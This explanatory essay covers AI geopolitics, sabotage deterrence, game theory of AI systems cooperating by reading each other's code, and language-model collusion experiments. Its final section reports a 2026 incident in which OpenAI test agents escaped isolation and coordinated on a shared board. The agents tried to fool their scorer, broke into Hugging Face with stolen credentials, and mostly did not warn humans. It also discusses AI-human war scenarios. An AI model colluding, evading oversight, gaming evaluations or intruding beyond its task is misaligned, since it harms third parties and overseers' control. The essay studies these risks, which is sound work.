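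Trump's opposition to global rules may leave room for a deal between the US and China. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism.

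Trump and Aschenbrenner both want a national lead but differ on what to do with it. Aschenbrenner would use part of that lead for safety work and then use American power to enforce rules on everyone else. In Shenzhen, Trump announced no plan to do either, and a ban on "anything to control" AI would seem to rule out the rules Aschenbrenner has in mind.

But the United States is building a coalition. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that the country and nine partners signed a declaration four days earlier on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies, but the signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

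The American lead is much smaller than Aschenbrenner hoped, so the United States is now racing without the margin he thought would make racing safe. Anthropic estimated in May that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but stressed that such estimates are uncertain. It says Chinese companies have stayed close by using smuggled chips and data centres abroad and by copying American models' outputs, and it wants the government to stop all three practices. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. A lead of several months might allow one six-month delay but leave almost no time for a second.

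### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect China to respond long before America could offer it a deal from a position of victory. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The reasoning goes like this:

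1. One state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. A rival cannot trust it to use the system peacefully, or even to keep control of it. Either failure could destroy the rival.
3. The rival can sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. The first state expects this, so it sees little point in trying.
5. The rival faces the same threat if it tries, so neither state makes a bid for dominance.

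In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible. They say the most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that states cannot easily put them underground, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

States would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. A mild first response gives the other side a chance to back down. The main red line, meaning the activity that would provoke an attack, is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human help.

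Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on stopping a project before it is finished rather than on threatening to retaliate after an attack. A state can therefore be deterred even if it would never find out who had sabotaged it. They compare this with America's efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But China could do far more damage to the United States in return than Iran could, so the comparison is little help in judging whether either side would dare to act.

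### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

A bid for dominance could be worth trying even if it would probably fail. If success is worth 100 points, the attempt costs 10 and sabotage stops it with probability m, then the bid is worth

100(1 − m) − 10,

which is negative only if m is above 0.9.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that sabotage would be nearly that reliable. Developers who detect sabotage in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11% of those it could have. Computing equipment spread over many sites, with different hardware and operators, would be even harder to disable. In strategy exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed both down.

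If sabotage works 60% of the time, the bid in the example is worth 30 points. The rival could still deter it by threatening further damage if its sabotage succeeds. Further damage of P points lowers the bid's value to 30 − 0.6P, so P must be above 50 to make that value negative. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes a bid fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the other side suffer for trying. Punishment would mean attacking targets unrelated to the dangerous project, which is more likely to start a war.

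Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it also refused inspections and talks, its rivals would know what it was planning. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay superintelligence, but with it they give up part of the claim that nobody would try to build it. They hope only to delay a destabilising bid for some years, until states can set up something more stable.

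### Lines that nobody can see

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. AI research, by contrast, changes gradually, and MIRI warns that a state could approach recursive self-improvement in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced models were increasingly doing AI research themselves, the kind of gradual change MIRI warns about.

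Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a recursion could begin inside a company's data centre without any outward sign. David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, worries that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the process turned out to be faster.

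Intelligence agencies would also make mistakes. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and that an agency identifies 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If the government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan would help by introducing inspections. MIRI finds this circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state can't make the threat convincing if it needs inspections to know when to carry it out. Spying could start the process, but it would be least reliable just when a mistaken attack could prevent any agreement.

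It is also uncertain whether leaders would give the order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation and that past sabotage has mostly happened during wars. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. So the plans will probably exist, but a president would still have to decide to use them. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan treats MAIM as an example of the "hype" about military AI.

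*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the threat of sabotage could slow development and leave more time for safety research, but expects the delay to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will weaken the threat. It also warns that each state would want AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, which might make the systems more likely to seek power.

MIRI would set the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place, which spies and inspectors can observe more easily. That would bring deterrence close to the draft treaty, which limits the same things. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to agreement, since states are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

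In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Intrusions like these add another risk, because a state that discovered one during a crisis might mistake it for sabotage by a rival, and a state that had carried out sabotage could blame a runaway agent. Sabotage might still stop a project if nobody knew who was responsible, but the victim could retaliate against the wrong country.

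The Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence of what China would do if it thought America was about to build superintelligence. Trump said that Americans had "just invented SI", and Xi asked for coordination. Taken literally, Trump's words would be a strong reason for China to attack American data centres, but his administration uses the term for AI in general.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both assume that a state could turn a short lead in AI into overwhelming power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they think that, like electricity and the internet, it may change society enormously but will take decades to do so, and that people can stay in control of it.

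"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to use those products well. Each step has its own delays. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power station opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

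If armies adopt AI slowly too, being first to build a model matters less. Say one army takes ten years to turn a new model into working weapons and tactics, while its rival gets a similar model six months later but needs only nine years. The rival finishes six months ahead. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay can't be used to rebut Aschenbrenner on this point. Anthropic claims that authoritarian governments could deploy new military abilities "in weeks, not years", and notes that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Neither point shows how long it would take to reorganise a whole army.

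Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to deal with the risks of civilian AI in each industry. They don't think competition always rewards carelessness. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for example, have tended to fall behind. They expect people to keep control of AI by monitoring it, limiting what each system can access and requiring systems to prove themselves on small tasks before getting larger ones. Systems that behave well while waiting for a chance to act against people, as Karnofsky imagines, would pass those tests.

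Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, so such limits would be hard to enforce, and relying on a few systems would expose many users to the same flaws. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could protect whistleblowers, collect reports of accidents, hire more technical experts and help defenders use AI to find security flaws. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they might not be enough if the danger arrived within months.

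Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave some support to the case for resilience. The model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox web browser, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, which made a widely used product safer.

But it did so in weeks rather than decades. Neither software companies nor hackers need to rebuild a factory before they can use a new model. Anthropic also gave the model only to selected partners, so the defenders' head start depended on the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

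The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are harder to reconcile with an account of slow adoption, because the agents caused harm without being adopted by hospitals, factories or armies. Tighter limits on the agents' access, which Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, might have prevented the harm. But a developer would have to apply those limits while still building and testing its systems, and regulators who deal with AI one industry at a time mostly see products already in use.

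## Could AI systems with different goals make deals and keep them?

Yudkowsky expects AI systems with different goals to make deals against people and keep them. Drexler thinks people can choose conditions in which such deals fail, while Clifton worries that AI systems will fail to make the deals that people need. Each view depends on how well one AI system can tell what another will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested players normally both defect. Programs might cooperate instead, because they can read each other's code.

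### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to a computer that runs both. Each program can read the other's code, so both players might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 3 points each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. This works even if the players never meet again and no court can enforce the deal. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

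This rule is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) expect a world of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. A player could instead accept any program on a list, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance.

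A program could also run the other one to see what it does. But if each begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. One solution is for each program to cooperate 5% of the time without running the other, and otherwise to run the other and copy what it does. Each layer of simulation then has a 5% chance of being the last, so the process takes about 20 layers on average. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.2 on average, which is much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs relying on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, unless they share a source of random numbers.

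### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that checks how the other program will behave instead of comparing text. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

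Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection would also seem consistent, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

Call the two programs X and Y. The argument goes like this:

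1. X's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that Y cooperates, and Y's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that X does.
2. Suppose there is a proof that X and Y both cooperate. Then there is a proof that each of them cooperates, so both do.
3. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so the formal system can carry it out. It can therefore prove that if "X and Y both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
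4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that X and Y both cooperate.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates.

There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot looks only for a proof of cooperation and defects if it finds none.

To see why Löb's theorem holds here, let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then X and Y both cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and by step 3 they do. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to FairBot in the same way, and makes explicit the assumption that whatever the system proves is true.

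FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and sometimes if they use different systems of logic. They don't need unlimited time either. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 5 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. An AI system that followed this rule would keep deals with partners who could refuse to cooperate, but take advantage of people who were kind to it no matter what it did.

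Two programs that cooperate conditionally can still fail to cooperate with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs a program like FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The program like FairBot can't be exploited, so it must defect, while its mirror image cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

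### Copies and near copies

Copies of the same model might cooperate without reading each other's code. Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard, an early writer on programs that read each other, who compares two rational players to two good students given the same arithmetic problem. Because both players will reach the same answer, each can expect the other to cooperate if it cooperates itself.

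This disputed reasoning gives less support to cooperation as the two players become less alike, even for an agent that accepts it. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability b. Cooperating is worth 3b points, and defecting is worth b + 5(1 − b), or 5 − 4b. Cooperating is better only if b is above 5/7, or about 71%.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption that makes cooperation easier. An agent that considers breaking a plan assumes that a similar agent will probably break it too, and will otherwise stick to it. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a similarity above 50% is enough for cooperation. But exact copies are rare, since they need the same model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions. Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. If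 each of 19 other systems would independently follow an agent's choice with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them would is only about 38%.

Kundu and colleagues told each of nine language models that it was playing the prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a given similarity to it, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less and less as the score rose, until it stopped cooperating altogether.

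The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff rather than the good of both players, which suggests that models with different goals could cooperate for the same reason. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models were more favourable to this kind of reasoning.

However, the models often accepted poor evidence of similarity. When the researchers said that a similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, treated it as meaningless. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%. After reading each other's reasoning, the models also tended to judge that they were very similar to each other, even on a test of expert knowledge where their answers differed widely. A real plot between such models could fail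 if they overestimated their similarity. People could also use false scores to make agents trust a partner that would betray them, though criminals could do the same to agents doing honest work.

### What the theorems leave out

FairBot is a few lines of code with a clear rule, whereas a trained neural network is a vast collection of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove what one will do in a negotiation. Proofs are hard even for tiny programs. Duclaux and colleagues spent about two months producing 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics for their theory, most of it written by AI agents. Two of the pairings among their eight main programs still depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

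AI systems might settle for partial information instead. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this by giving their eight programs clues about which program they were facing. In one set of simulations, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 48%, every population ended up cooperating fully. When the programs needed only 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, or 7% if the clues came from the code's text rather than the program's behaviour.

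This supports Drexler's advice to limit what AI systems can learn about each other, although limits that stop cautious systems may not stop less cautious ones. The exact thresholds mean little for real AI systems, because they come from a small set of programs that the researchers chose.

Each party must also know that the code it sees is the code that will run. Suppose an AI system shows its partner a copy of FairBot but runs a program that always defects. The partner cooperates, and the defector gets 5 points. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what they do without changing what the other sees, they can reach only the stable outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both defect. Testing the other system beforehand doesn't solve this if that system can tell when it is being tested.

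Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could support honest cooperation by confirming which program is running. But AI systems rarely control the computers they run on. Even if a system shows its code honestly and means to keep a deal, its developer might retrain it the next day.

Even perfect transparency doesn't determine which deal AI systems should make. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any outcome of the game that leaves each at least as well off as it could guarantee for itself. If two AI systems submit programs that each accept only a division the other rejects, they will fight, as in a commitment race. They would need some way to choose a division before they commit.

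Two AI systems could read each other's code and still disagree about how strong each of them is, because some information can remain private. A system's code might reveal the worst offer it would accept, but not how many hidden computers it can use or whether its developer is about to shut it down.

### Tests with language models

Language models can already predict what simple programs will do fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Newer models may do better, but a 12% error rate would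 be serious in a plot that a single mistake could ruin.

The researchers then had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents saw their opponent's previous program and rewrote their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their points without deceiving anyone, others to deceive where it helped, and others simply to maximise their points. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a contest in which successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the honest and the deceptive agents could last. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told simply to maximise their points displaced both.

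These results are weaker evidence for deals based on code than they may seem. Each program played ten rounds, so it could respond to what its opponent had done instead of relying on the opponent's code. The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents in the prisoner's dilemma settled on simple rules like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

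In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) reports that reading code helped even less in a 2013 tournament, where the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass suggests using plain-language strategies instead. In his game, a language model reads both players' strategies, and then one player decides whether to share a sum of money equally with the other or keep it all. Nine strategies each played both roles against all the others. The highest-scoring strategy shared only with players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

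One of the conditional strategies refused to share with players that were too generous to selfish ones. Another protected generous players by refusing to share with anyone who exploited them. As a result, the two strategies refused to share with each other. AI systems that all favour cooperation could similarly fail to cooperate because they disagree about whom to punish.

Glass's method doesn't need formal proofs, and it seems closer to how AI agents would learn about each other. But it relies on a judge to carry out each strategy as written, and two AI systems plotting in secret might not have one.

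### Whether people could be better partners

People might offer AI systems a better deal than the systems could offer each other. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is pessimistic about such bargains. He applies Fearon's account of war to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly equal to that of humans. (He leaves out much more powerful systems because they would have little reason to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants.)

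Goldstein thinks AI systems could fight people without a government of their own. They could begin with strikes, pool money through cryptocurrencies and punish uncooperative systems with cyberattacks. These attacks would let them enforce deals without reading each other's code. Even poorly coordinated systems could fight a guerrilla war.

He expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. He also expects power to shift rapidly. Suppose people and an AI system are dividing 100 points, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. The system has a 20% chance of winning now but will have a 60% chance next year. War now is worth 80 − 10 = 70 points to people. If they wait, and the two sides then agree to split equally the 20 points saved by avoiding war, people will get only 40. They therefore have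 a reason to attack now, even if the system sincerely promises to be generous later.

Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI abilities. If a cap kept an AI system's chance of winning a war next year to 25%, people could expect 75 points from a peaceful deal, more than they could expect from war. But the cap would have to cover rival developers too, or a stronger system could appear elsewhere.

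Two AI systems could have trouble keeping a deal if one of them is about to become much stronger. For example, if one expects its developer to double its computing power next month, the other has a reason to betray it now. Similar training might help the systems understand each other, but it wouldn't prevent this shift in power.

Goldstein's other worry is that people and AI systems would lack focal points, which are obvious options that each side expects the other to choose. Human enemies can limit a war by sparing each other's cities and civilians or by not crossing a river. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so an offer to spare these would mean little. Both sides might want a limited war but fail to find a limit they would both respect.

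He therefore suggests making AI systems more like people, and perhaps giving them territory. This could help the two sides agree on limits, but it would also give the systems a safer base and more resources, which might cause the kind of power shift he wants to prevent.

People would have some advantages as partners if they learned to read AI systems reliably. If they can verify that a system has bound itself to cooperate if and only if they do, their best choice is to cooperate. They can also act first and in public, so the system wouldn't need to read human minds. Researchers can't yet verify this about a trained network, and Ruthenis would expect a superintelligence to fool any method they used.

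Small deals require less trust than large ones. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts would allow many small trades instead of one large bargain. Suppose an AI system offers to sell research to people. If they pay for all of it in advance, they could lose the full price. If they buy it in ten parts and pay for each on delivery, the system risks losing the payment for only one part, because it can stop work if they don't pay. A court could also order them to pay for that part.

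But the system would have to trust people to keep these rights in place. A legislature could repeal them once it had the research it wanted, and a weak AI system couldn't stop the repeal. A system strong enough to stop it would be much harder to control if it turned against people. Goldstein proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing states or in a democratic state of their own. This might protect their rights without force, but software is easy to copy, so if every copy had a vote, whoever could run the most copies might win every election.

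## How some 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated for several days without the proofs of each other's behaviour that FairBots rely on. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

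The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which analyses the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The two reports mostly agree about what happened but differ on what the agents wanted.

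### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, and under the instructions it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days.

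Some tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the more time agents were given to work, the more likely they were to join the discussion.

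The stuck agents looked for anything that might help. They all installed software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces that other agents had left. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the store to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

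OpenAI had missed earlier signs of this. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same store since May, during training. On 27 June, security staff linked an alert to agents using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The store crashed a week later under heavy use by agents, and OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response didn't yet understand how significant the messages were. The test resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents were writing to each other again.

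### Requests, assignments and vetoes

On the first evening the agents mostly asked each other for help, but later they mostly shared what they had found. Wijk and colleagues count about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 that asked for something and fewer than 4,000 that coordinated work, for instance by claiming a job or telling others to stop. Agents with the same task often formed teams.

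About ten hours after the first request, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had posted that request, but with a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate, and sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became more active.

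The agents also made rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to wait or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate with a copy checked how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Another asked everyone to wait, then found that someone had overwritten its work, and suspected that the culprit was reckless or malicious.

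Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to add digital signatures, which show who sent a message but not whether the sender will keep a promise. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents' largest projects were based on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of the first request, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would look through the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI wasn't using that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool it.

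### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments were likely to make the agent that tried them fail its own task. For example, an agent could set up a way to observe the scorer, but the scorer ran only after that agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so only the other agents would get the result. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for volunteers with little budget left.

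One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but concluded that fairness required it to go ahead. It probably went ahead, although the investigators aren't certain. In another experiment, the volunteer never came back, and the other agents warned each other not to try the same thing. The agent that first proposed observing the scorer eventually removed its own experiment because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

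The argument about having nothing to lose was important because it meant that many of the sacrifices required very little concern for others. Many agents had already seen the flag for their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it. They called themselves "poisoned". Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that giving up this chance to run an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The experiment would produce three extra passes on average, so the agent should go ahead if it values another agent's pass at more than about 0.7% of its own. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at more than 20% of its own. One agent agreed to give up a very large remaining budget, but it thought its own chances might be close to zero.

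Wijk and colleagues noticed only a few explicit trades and saw no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. However, each agent passed or failed on its own task, so one agent's success took nothing away from another, and the agents did not face a prisoner's dilemma. We can therefore learn little from the incident about how agents would behave if they were rivals.

### Why they joined the attack

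On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used them and flaws in the company's software to enter its internal systems and copy private data. After one agent showed that the attack could work, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

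| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what they could find | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI instead says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference matters for explaining why they cooperated, because a stolen solution helps only agents with that task, while a way to fool the scorer could help everyone on the board. Agents with different tasks therefore had a selfish reason to work together. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, although the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

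Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person, and the third agent dropped it. The agent that objected used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

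The agent that refused didn't stop the attack, because hundreds of others were still taking part. It could have done more by warning a human. An AI search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one, and some reported their concerns to the message board instead.

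If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or less than one in 100,000. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance that none would is about 30%. Either these agents were extremely unlikely to warn anyone, or similar agents tended to make the same choice. Both possibilities weaken a safety plan that relies on one agent in a large group speaking up. But OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to report the attack and no reward for reporting it, so we don't know whether a reporting channel or a reward would have helped.

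Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. OpenAI noticed the attack only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test had used keys left behind by the first group to break into OpenAI's own systems. These later agents ran on a different model and had not been part of the attack.

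### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

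OpenAI could remove anything from the report that wasn't already public. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators when making some decisions about the report, though they stand by their findings.

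The three investigators had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no specific case of it lying, but can't be sure they would have noticed. The findings about motives and about warning humans are therefore less certain than the message count, which comes from the board itself.

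### Copies that had learned to work together

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI systems from different developers, or with conflicting goals, would work together. The investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to leave out essential context, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

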